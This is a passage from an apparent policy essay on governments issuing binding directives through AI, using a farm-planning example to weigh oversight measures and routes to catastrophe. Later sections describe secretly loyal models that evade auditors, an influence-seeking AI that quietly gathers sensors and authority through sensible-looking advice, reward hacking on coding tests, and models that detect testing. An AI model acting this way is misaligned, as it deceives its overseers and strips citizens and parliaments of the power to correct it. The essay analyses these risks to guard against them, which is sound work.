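On a looser reading, the ministry must defend its own reasons for relying on the system. It might say that the system raised yields by 4% over three years of trials, including one dry spring. An official could explain this and a court could test it. The looser reading seems more workable, because it doesn't force a government to ignore good evidence. But it tells the individual grower only why the ministry trusts the system, not why she has to plant 14 hectares when her neighbour has to plant six.

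The computer scientist Bryan Ford (2020), in *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy*, would forbid government by AI policy directive altogether. He borrows a distinction from software design between mechanisms, which are tools that can serve many purposes, and policy, which determines how to use them. He would let an AI measure how fast a car is going, but not decide whether the police should stop the driver. It could identify houses and roads in aerial photographs, but not even suggest which neighbourhoods need more policing.

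Ford gives four reasons against letting AI govern. People should live under rules that they can understand and contest. AI absorbs biases from its data, including many that nobody thinks to look for. It treats the past as a guide to what is right. Its aims would also drift away from those of the people it governs, who couldn't hold it to account. He argues that having a human approve the AI's recommendations doesn't solve this, because people will get used to accepting them. He also rejects having the AI write a readable set of rules, because many different sets could meet the same criteria and the AI will pick the one that best fits past mistakes.

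Ford's third reason is weaker now than it was in 2020, because systems that search for policies in a simulator don't have to copy past decisions. The land-use planners found plans that no government had tried. His fourth reason doesn't depend on the technology, and a more capable AI could make the problem worse.

The line between mechanism and policy is also hard to draw. Measuring soil moisture is mechanism, and an order to plant sorghum is policy. But suppose an AI forecasts the harvest at 0%, 4% and 12% sorghum, and the forecast for 12% is by far the highest. The AI has recommended nothing, yet most ministers would choose 12%. If Ford's rule allows such forecasts, AI can still steer policy, but forbidding them would give up much of AI's value to a country trying to avoid hunger. The rule, like any ban, also can't stop an official from asking a chatbot for advice at home.

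The rule still has one advantage over Caputo's proposals, since it doesn't rely on people being able to evaluate the AI's policy advice. It might work best for choices that are mostly about values. A legislature could let AI estimate what each size of reserve would cost and how much it would reduce the risk of famine, but forbid it to rank the options.

### Asking a sample of citizens

A citizens' assembly could make that ranking. Organisers choose its members by lot to roughly match the population, and the members hear evidence, discuss it and vote. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended ending the country's near-total constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum the next year.

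AI can help the members find common ground. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Science* on experiments with more than 5,700 people in Britain. People in small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model then drafted a statement that it predicted the group would endorse, and revised it in response to their criticism. People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

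An assembly on farm policy could decide how much more people should pay for bread to lower the risk of famine, and how growers and city families should share the losses if a crop fails. It couldn't check a directive every week, since the Irish members spent five weekends on one subject. The ministry would use the assembly's answers to set the system's score and limits, and would still need other checks on the directives.

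Whoever prepares the evidence can steer the result, and an AI that summarises 4,000 pages for the members has many chances to do so. Competing summaries from the growers' union and a consumer group would reduce that risk. The lottery could also leave out northern growers. If they make up 2% of the population, an assembly of 100 will include two of them on average, but it has a 13% chance of including none. The organisers could reserve seats for growers, but someone would have to decide how many.

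### Expiry dates, narrow mandates and a tested fallback

A legislature could also write the AI into the law. Cuéllar and Huq (2022), in *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, imagine a pollution limit that a learning algorithm keeps adjusting as factories respond to it, and a vaccine programme that reallocates doses as a disease spreads. They see a democratic advantage in this, because the algorithm needs a specified goal and trade-offs, which the public can argue about, while an ordinary statute can leave them vague.

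People still make the important judgments in such a law, but earlier and less visibly, when engineers design the system. A law that updates itself could also outlast the majority that passed it. Suppose parliament tells the farm system in 2027 to maximise food per hectare. By 2045 most voters may care more about groundwater, but the system would still issue directives that serve the old goal, and it would adapt to new conditions so well that no crisis would force parliament to review it.

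If the system's mandate expired every three years, members of parliament would have to vote for the goal again or let it lapse. But renewals can become routine. Under an American law of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it, and presidents have kept extending the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. A better rule would have someone other than the user of the power decide on renewal, and would require fresh evidence, such as a comparison of the system's forecasts with what happened.

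A narrow mandate limits how much harm one directive can do. Parliament could let the system move up to 3% of the wheat land a year and require a vote for anything larger. Reaching 12% would then take four years, and the ministry would see three harvests before the last step. The drawback is delay when the system is right and the danger is near. The limit also needs to apply to the cumulative total, because otherwise four small steps could add up to a change that parliament would have rejected as a single plan.

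Neither device works if the country has no other plan. A parliament that lets the mandate lapse in March, with planting due in April, needs something to send to the growers. The ministry could keep a fallback ready by having its own staff plan for 5% of the land every year without the AI. If the AI's plans yield 3% more, this would reduce the harvest by 0.15%, or about half a day's consumption a year in a country that grows all its own grain. The ministry would keep people who know how to write a planting plan, and it would find out each autumn how good their plans were.

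The loss grows as the AI's advantage over human planners grows. If the AI's plans yielded 30% more, the same arrangement would mean losing five and a half days' consumption a year, and growers in the districts that people planned would ask why they had to be poorer than their neighbours. The ministry could compensate them or rotate the districts, though with rotation its staff would know less about each one. A fallback that works for 5% of the land might fail when the ministry has to apply it everywhere in three weeks, so a full rehearsal on paper every few years would be worth the staff time.

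### What politicians propose

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham wants them to sign a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The compact would have four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

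Burnham's main concern is AI that improves itself without human direction, and the proposal is aimed more at developers than at governments that use their products. The first guardrail requires that people be able to switch the system off and to tell when it is going wrong. A ministry that approved every directive but couldn't tell good ones from bad would fail the second requirement, even though it could claim to be in control because it could switch the system off at any time. Burnham has promised details of new international standards, which may show how to test whether that requirement is met.

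Some American lawmakers want to forbid particular uses of AI. A California legislator proposed a constitutional amendment to stop anyone from using AI to draft the state's laws, according to an NPR report carried by WCBE, an Ohio radio station, in December 2026. "AI is not the 4th branch of government," the legislator said. A Nevada bill from 2025 would have barred police officers from writing reports with AI and teachers from using it to plan lessons, according to Nevada Current's *Lawmaker seeks to establish guardrails, ‘some accountability’ around artificial intelligence* (2025).

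A ban on drafting bills with AI covers the wrong step, though it is easy to explain to voters. It would let a legislator ask a chatbot how much wheat land to convert and type "12%" into a bill herself, but it would stop a colleague who had worked out the number with three agronomists from using a chatbot to tidy the grammar. Requiring legislators to disclose which of a bill's numbers and exceptions came from an AI would be more useful. The council in Kingsland, Georgia, might have read its data centre ordinance more carefully if members had known that a chatbot wrote most of it.

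## How could government by directive end in catastrophe?

After the sorghum harvest failed, northern growers could replant wheat the next spring. In a catastrophe, by contrast, people would either die in very large numbers or lose the power to correct the system that had harmed them. This could happen in several ways. One mistake could affect every farm in the same season. Institutions could come to need people so little that they stopped serving the public. Somebody could secretly steer the system, or the system could pursue goals of its own. People would have to intervene at a different point in each case.

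### One mistake on every farm

Suppose a ministry replaces 100 district planners with a single AI because it makes better plans than any of them. The AI underestimates how badly a new mould damages sorghum, so it tells every district to plant too much. The crop fails everywhere at once, the shortfall exceeds the grain reserve, and neighbouring countries that use the same model have no grain to sell.

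How bad this gets depends on how far the planning errors coincide. If the districts are the same size, and errors make each district's harvest vary with a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of the national harvest is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

where *n* is the number of districts and ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two of them. Take 100 districts and a σ of 10%. If the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), the national figure is only 1%, because a bad plan in one district is usually offset by a good one in another. If every district makes the same error (ρ = 1), nothing offsets it and the figure is 10%.

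In a country that normally grows exactly what it eats, a 60-day reserve covers a shortfall of about 16%. If the errors follow a bell curve, identical errors would exhaust that reserve in about one year in 20, while unrelated errors practically never would. A 95-day reserve would cut the risk from identical errors to about one year in 200, so the larger reserve in the sorghum directive would protect people against mistakes in the rest of the directive.

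Human planners share errors too, because they read the same textbooks and use the same weather service. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.3, the national figure is 5.5%, and adding more districts would hardly reduce it. A single AI would be as safe as the planners if its errors were about 45% smaller than theirs. The case against one central model is therefore weaker in a country whose planners already think alike.

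A shared error in lending could reinforce itself. If every state bank used a model that wrongly rated sorghum farms as bad risks, all the banks would stop lending to those farms at once. Farmers would sell land to repay their debts, land prices would fall, and the next round of data would seem to confirm the model's rating. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) warns that institutions with similar AI models can start to behave alike, and *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) reports that regulators increasingly monitor the risks of shared infrastructure. Neither paper quantifies the danger.

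The American maize blight of 1970 is a clearer precedent. By then most of the country's maize carried a genetic trait that made hybrid seed cheaper to produce, and a new strain of fungus attacked plants with that trait. The country lost about 15% of its maize harvest, but recovered quickly because seed companies still had seed without the trait. Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban shows that a government can impose one mistake on every farm without AI.

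The ministry can prevent this kind of failure by limiting how widely it applies a directive. If a plan would cut yields by 30%, trying it on a tenth of the land first would reduce the national harvest by 3%. If the plan would raise yields by 3%, the country would miss a gain of 2.7% in one harvest. But a mould that appears only in wet springs might not show up in the first year, so the ministry would also need to keep some land permanently under plans from a different source.

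### Reliance that grows by sensible steps

A central bank could lose control of its policy without making any obvious mistake. Say it buys an AI to check its economists' inflation forecasts. The AI's forecasts turn out to be better, so the economists start with its recommendation and check that instead. They rarely find anything wrong, and after a few years they check only that the software is working and the data have arrived. New recruits no longer need to learn the theory. Eventually nobody at the bank knows which economic theories the system relies on.

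By then, newspapers criticise the governor for doing whatever the AI recommends, and criticise her again when she departs from its advice and inflation rises. She still has all her legal powers, but when a legislator asks why interest rates went up, she can only read out the AI's summary. The best time to prevent this was when the economists stopped checking the recommendations, because they could still make forecasts of their own. Twenty years later, the bank would have to train a new generation of economists before it could resume checking.

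Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that something similar could happen to whole societies. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people's work and thought.
2. As AI replaces that work and thought, institutions have less reason to serve people, and votes and purchases lose some of their force.
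3. Competition rewards the firms and states that replace people soonest.
4. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in the others. A company that needs no workers, for example, can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that suit it.
5. People could therefore lose their influence permanently even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

Today, growers who object to the sorghum order can refuse to plant, and the ministry can't ignore them because the cities need their grain. If the ministry had driverless tractors, it could plant the crop without them.

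Paul Christiano gave an earlier version of this worry in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure over short periods, such as reducing reported crimes, but less well for what they actually want, which is less crime. As AI improves, it advances the easily measured goals faster than the others, and legislation might become very good at seeming to solve problems. People would notice at first and choose better measures. Later, choosing measures would become too complex for them, and they would give that job to another AI with a measurable target of its own. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because for a while they really would be getting richer.

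Some of the best evidence about how reliance on AI grows step by step comes from AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by AI rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. The company's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

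Pistillo and colleagues also explain why the pressure to automate reviews grows. If a directive has to pass five human reviews that take a week each, automating the first cuts the total from five weeks to four. Automating the fourth cuts it from two weeks to one, and automating the last cuts it from a week to minutes. The last human review therefore looks the most wasteful, even though it may be the only check left that could catch a mistake.

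AI companies compete much more fiercely than ministries do, though, and even in those companies people set the broad direction of research and make the most consequential decisions. Deferring to an AI also doesn't always mean losing power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that it depends on whether deference distorts their view of reality or leads them to judgements that aren't really theirs. A central banker who follows good advice and could still explain it has lost very little power.

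*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more sceptical, arguing that people who own capital or hold high office would keep their power if AI were aligned, meaning it reliably did what they intended. Truthful AI advisers would warn them before they lost control, and there are few enough leading states and companies that their heads could reach a deal. Its guess is that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as a small group taking over or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe. The process would also be slow, so people could study it and respond as it happened.

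This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but ministers and company heads could keep control while the northern growers lost theirs. The objection may also give too much weight to formal power. The British king, for example, decides almost nothing that ministers do in his name. Giving every grower a loyal AI representative would help somewhat, but *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* points out that states and corporations pursue goals too. The ministry and the seed companies would also have AI, and probably more of it.

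### Secret instructions

People trying to seize a country have usually needed soldiers to obey them and officials to run the ministries. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could remove this need. A head of government could have AI systems built to obey him personally, someone could secretly build a loyalty into them, or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself.

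Government by directive would make it easy to hide an AI's secret loyalty. An insider at the AI company could alter the farm model so that it favours his allies whenever two plans are about equally good. Over several years, seed contracts and cheap credit would go to his supporters, and awkward planting quotas to districts that vote against them. If the reasons filled 4,000 pages and nobody could follow them all, each decision would have a respectable explanation. By the time his opponents saw the pattern, his allies might be rich enough to win elections or control the courts.

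A milder version of this has already happened. In July 2025, users found that xAI's model Grok 4 sometimes consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI called this unintended. The article also describes a 2026 experiment in which Lamerton and Roger trained small models to favour a particular person or organisation under specific conditions. Auditors who could only question the models couldn't reliably tell them from normal ones, even when they knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for.

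*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes another experiment, in which auditors found a planted goal only when they could examine the model's weights and training data. The foundation also points out that all the bodies now able to evaluate the US government's models belong to the executive branch. AI companies depend on that branch for contracts and for licences to export chips, so they might shape a model to please it without being asked. The foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch.

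The time to stop a hidden loyalty is before the ministry starts using the model, by controlling who can alter it and letting outsiders inspect it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives a fairly hopeful assessment, because investigators can list the suspects. It puts the number of people who deserve close attention at about 25, or 500 to 2,000 if all technical insiders are included. An attacker would also probably have to instruct an AI research assistant, which would leave a record in plain language.

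A ministry could also look for favouritism afterwards. When two firms' bids for a contract are equally good, a fair system should choose each firm about half the time. Auditors using the field trials' thresholds would need about 194 such contracts to detect a shift from 50% to 60%. Testing 25 suspects this way would produce about one false alarm, while testing 2,000 would produce about 100. A patient insider who shifted only a few contracts could stay hidden for years.

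A ruler who openly writes an AI system's instructions doesn't need to make it secretly loyal to him. An audit might confirm that the system did exactly what he asked, and only a court or parliament with power of its own could stop him. Companies could also gain influence without plotting to. One expert surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, worried that people would delegate more and more decisions to tools owned by the top two AI companies.

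### A system with goals of its own

In an episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots*, a superintelligent yogurt gives the US government a plan to clear the national debt within a year and warns officials to follow it exactly. They deviate from the plan, as the yogurt knew they would, and the economy collapses. The yogurt then demands supreme executive power in return for a rescue plan. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) thinks the yogurt is best understood as the human elite that will control AI. Taken literally, though, the story is about an adviser that gains power through its policy advice.

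Christiano's essay describes a less dramatic route to catastrophe. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and an influence-seeking system would score well because AIs that do good work are used more widely. Such a system might make reasonable policy recommendations to gain influence. It would change its behaviour only once society had become too dependent on automated systems to recover if many of them failed together, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster. There might be no open conflict, and leaders could simply find that the automated bureaucracy ignored an order.

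Every directive leading to a catastrophe could be sensible. Suppose two planting plans have forecast gains of 3.0% and 2.9%, with a margin of error of one percentage point. The first needs a network of soil sensors that the system would run. An honest system might also recommend the first plan, so a reviewer would have no reason to object. But a system that always chose the option that gave it more power when two were nearly tied could gain the sensors, then control of irrigation, then the right to pay farmers directly. If parliament gave it 5% of the remaining human decisions each year, people would make about 36% of the original decisions after 20 years. Parliament might hand over just as much to an honest system that worked well, so people couldn't infer the system's aims from the growth of its powers.

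A check would work best when a directive gives the system itself more data, money or authority. Parliament could vote on those parts separately and ask a rival planner for the best plan without them. In the example, refusing the sensors would reduce the harvest by only about 0.1%. Separate votes would not catch influence that the system gained through people, such as by recommending reorganisations that also sidelined its critics, as Susan Calvin believed Asimov's Machines did.

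Current AI systems show some of the behaviour this scenario starts from. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem, or playing down their mistakes. *Fitness-Seekers*, also from Redwood Research, describes a possible AI that wants above all to be selected for use, even if this means giving up reward in training. Such an AI would closely resemble Christiano's influence-seeker.

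Tests may not identify a misaligned AI. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish normal models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Models also tend to suspect when they are being tested, which makes misalignment harder to detect. Pistillo and colleagues also warn of a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned AI helps to build its successor and passes on its misalignment.

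All this is still far from an AI that patiently gathers power through farm policy. Redwood Research describes today's misalignment as "still somewhat incoherent", and an AI that cheats on a coding test may have no aims beyond that test. No government is known to have found an AI using directives to gather power, but this is weak reassurance because none has given an AI a binding role in economic policy.

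### Would competition, elections or slow institutions stop it?

Competing AI models could expose one another's faults, as long as they don't all have the same ones. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that they are unlikely to share a secret loyalty, because one attacker would struggle to get into every company. They are more likely to share misalignment, because every company faces the same unsolved problem. The essay also says that one company will more likely than not pull ahead of the rest, which would leave nobody able to check its models properly.

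*What Success Might Look Like* describes a scenario in which competition works well. The head of an AI company can't follow her system's research, but AIs from another company question its plans, and the system explains the consequences in terms she understands. A human would never catch such a system lying, but another AI almost certainly would. The essay assumes that developers have solved the main technical problems, but says the arrangement will still fail eventually if people like her stop taking their jobs seriously.

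Elections are a stronger defence when voters can see the damage. Voters would notice bread prices rising after a failed harvest and could vote out the government responsible, but they would find it harder to notice that more seed contracts were gradually going to one firm. A new government might also have to get its planting plan from the same system, unless parliament had already arranged a tested fallback.

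Hadshar goes further and argues that elections could continue but stop mattering. In an interview with Qureshi, she describes an elite whose AI is so capable that they no longer need other people, even for the largest projects. There would still be laws and elections, and people could still threaten to strike, but none of this would restrain the elite. Her argument depends on AI replacing nearly all human work. As long as the state needs growers, drivers and soldiers, they can do serious damage to a government that steals an election if they refuse to work.

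In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, protests and new political movements. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Countries also have different laws and adopt AI at different speeds, so Jedlička doubts that people everywhere would lose power at the same time.

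This makes a worldwide loss of control less likely, and countries that kept human planners could send grain to one whose AI had failed. But resistance has to come early enough. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. Workers have more bargaining power while the factory still needs them and they can stop production. Christiano also expected states that held back to fall behind economically and militarily, which would pressure them to give in.

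Slow institutions allow time for such resistance, and they have experience with experts they can't fully understand. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that administrative law already governs agencies that know more than the legislatures and courts above them, and that may drift from their original purpose. It has rules on what a legislature may delegate and what procedures an agency must follow. These rules would help against an AI that oversteps its mandate, but less against one that stays within its mandate and asks parliament to widen it a little each year. Governments can also choose to move faster, as the UAE is doing with its two-year plan.

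### The harm that people do without AI

Human governments have also caused catastrophes. During China's Great Leap Forward, officials ordered farmers to plant seeds far too close together, and the state took grain based on inflated harvest reports. Most estimates of deaths in the 1959–61 famine range from 15 million to 45 million. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent enough that refusing to hand control to an aligned AI could be a grave mistake. It compares keeping humans in charge once such an AI exists to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

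Suppose an AI's better farm policy would save 500 lives a year but add some risk of a famine that kills 10 million people. It would save lives on average only if the added risk were below 1 in 20,000 a year. A good record could not realistically establish this, because it would take about 60,000 years without such a famine to be 95% confident. But the AI might instead reduce the risk of famine. If human rule carries a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of such a famine and the AI would halve it, the AI would save another 5,000 lives a year on average. Nobody has measured either risk well enough to decide between human and AI rule by this calculation.

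The comparison also depends on the country. The economist Amartya Sen observed that famines don't occur in functioning democracies with a free press, because governments that face voters have a strong reason to prevent them. Handing control to an AI system would prevent fewer deaths in a democracy than under a dictator. But a dictator is also the ruler most likely to use the system as Stalin used his knowledge of Ukraine's harvests, and the least likely to let outsiders inspect its instructions.

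People can reverse many human mistakes, as Sri Lanka's government did with most of its fertiliser ban. A country could lose that ability if it handed control to an AI that turned out not to be aligned. The argument for handing over power assumes that the AI is aligned, which is what people would find hardest to check.
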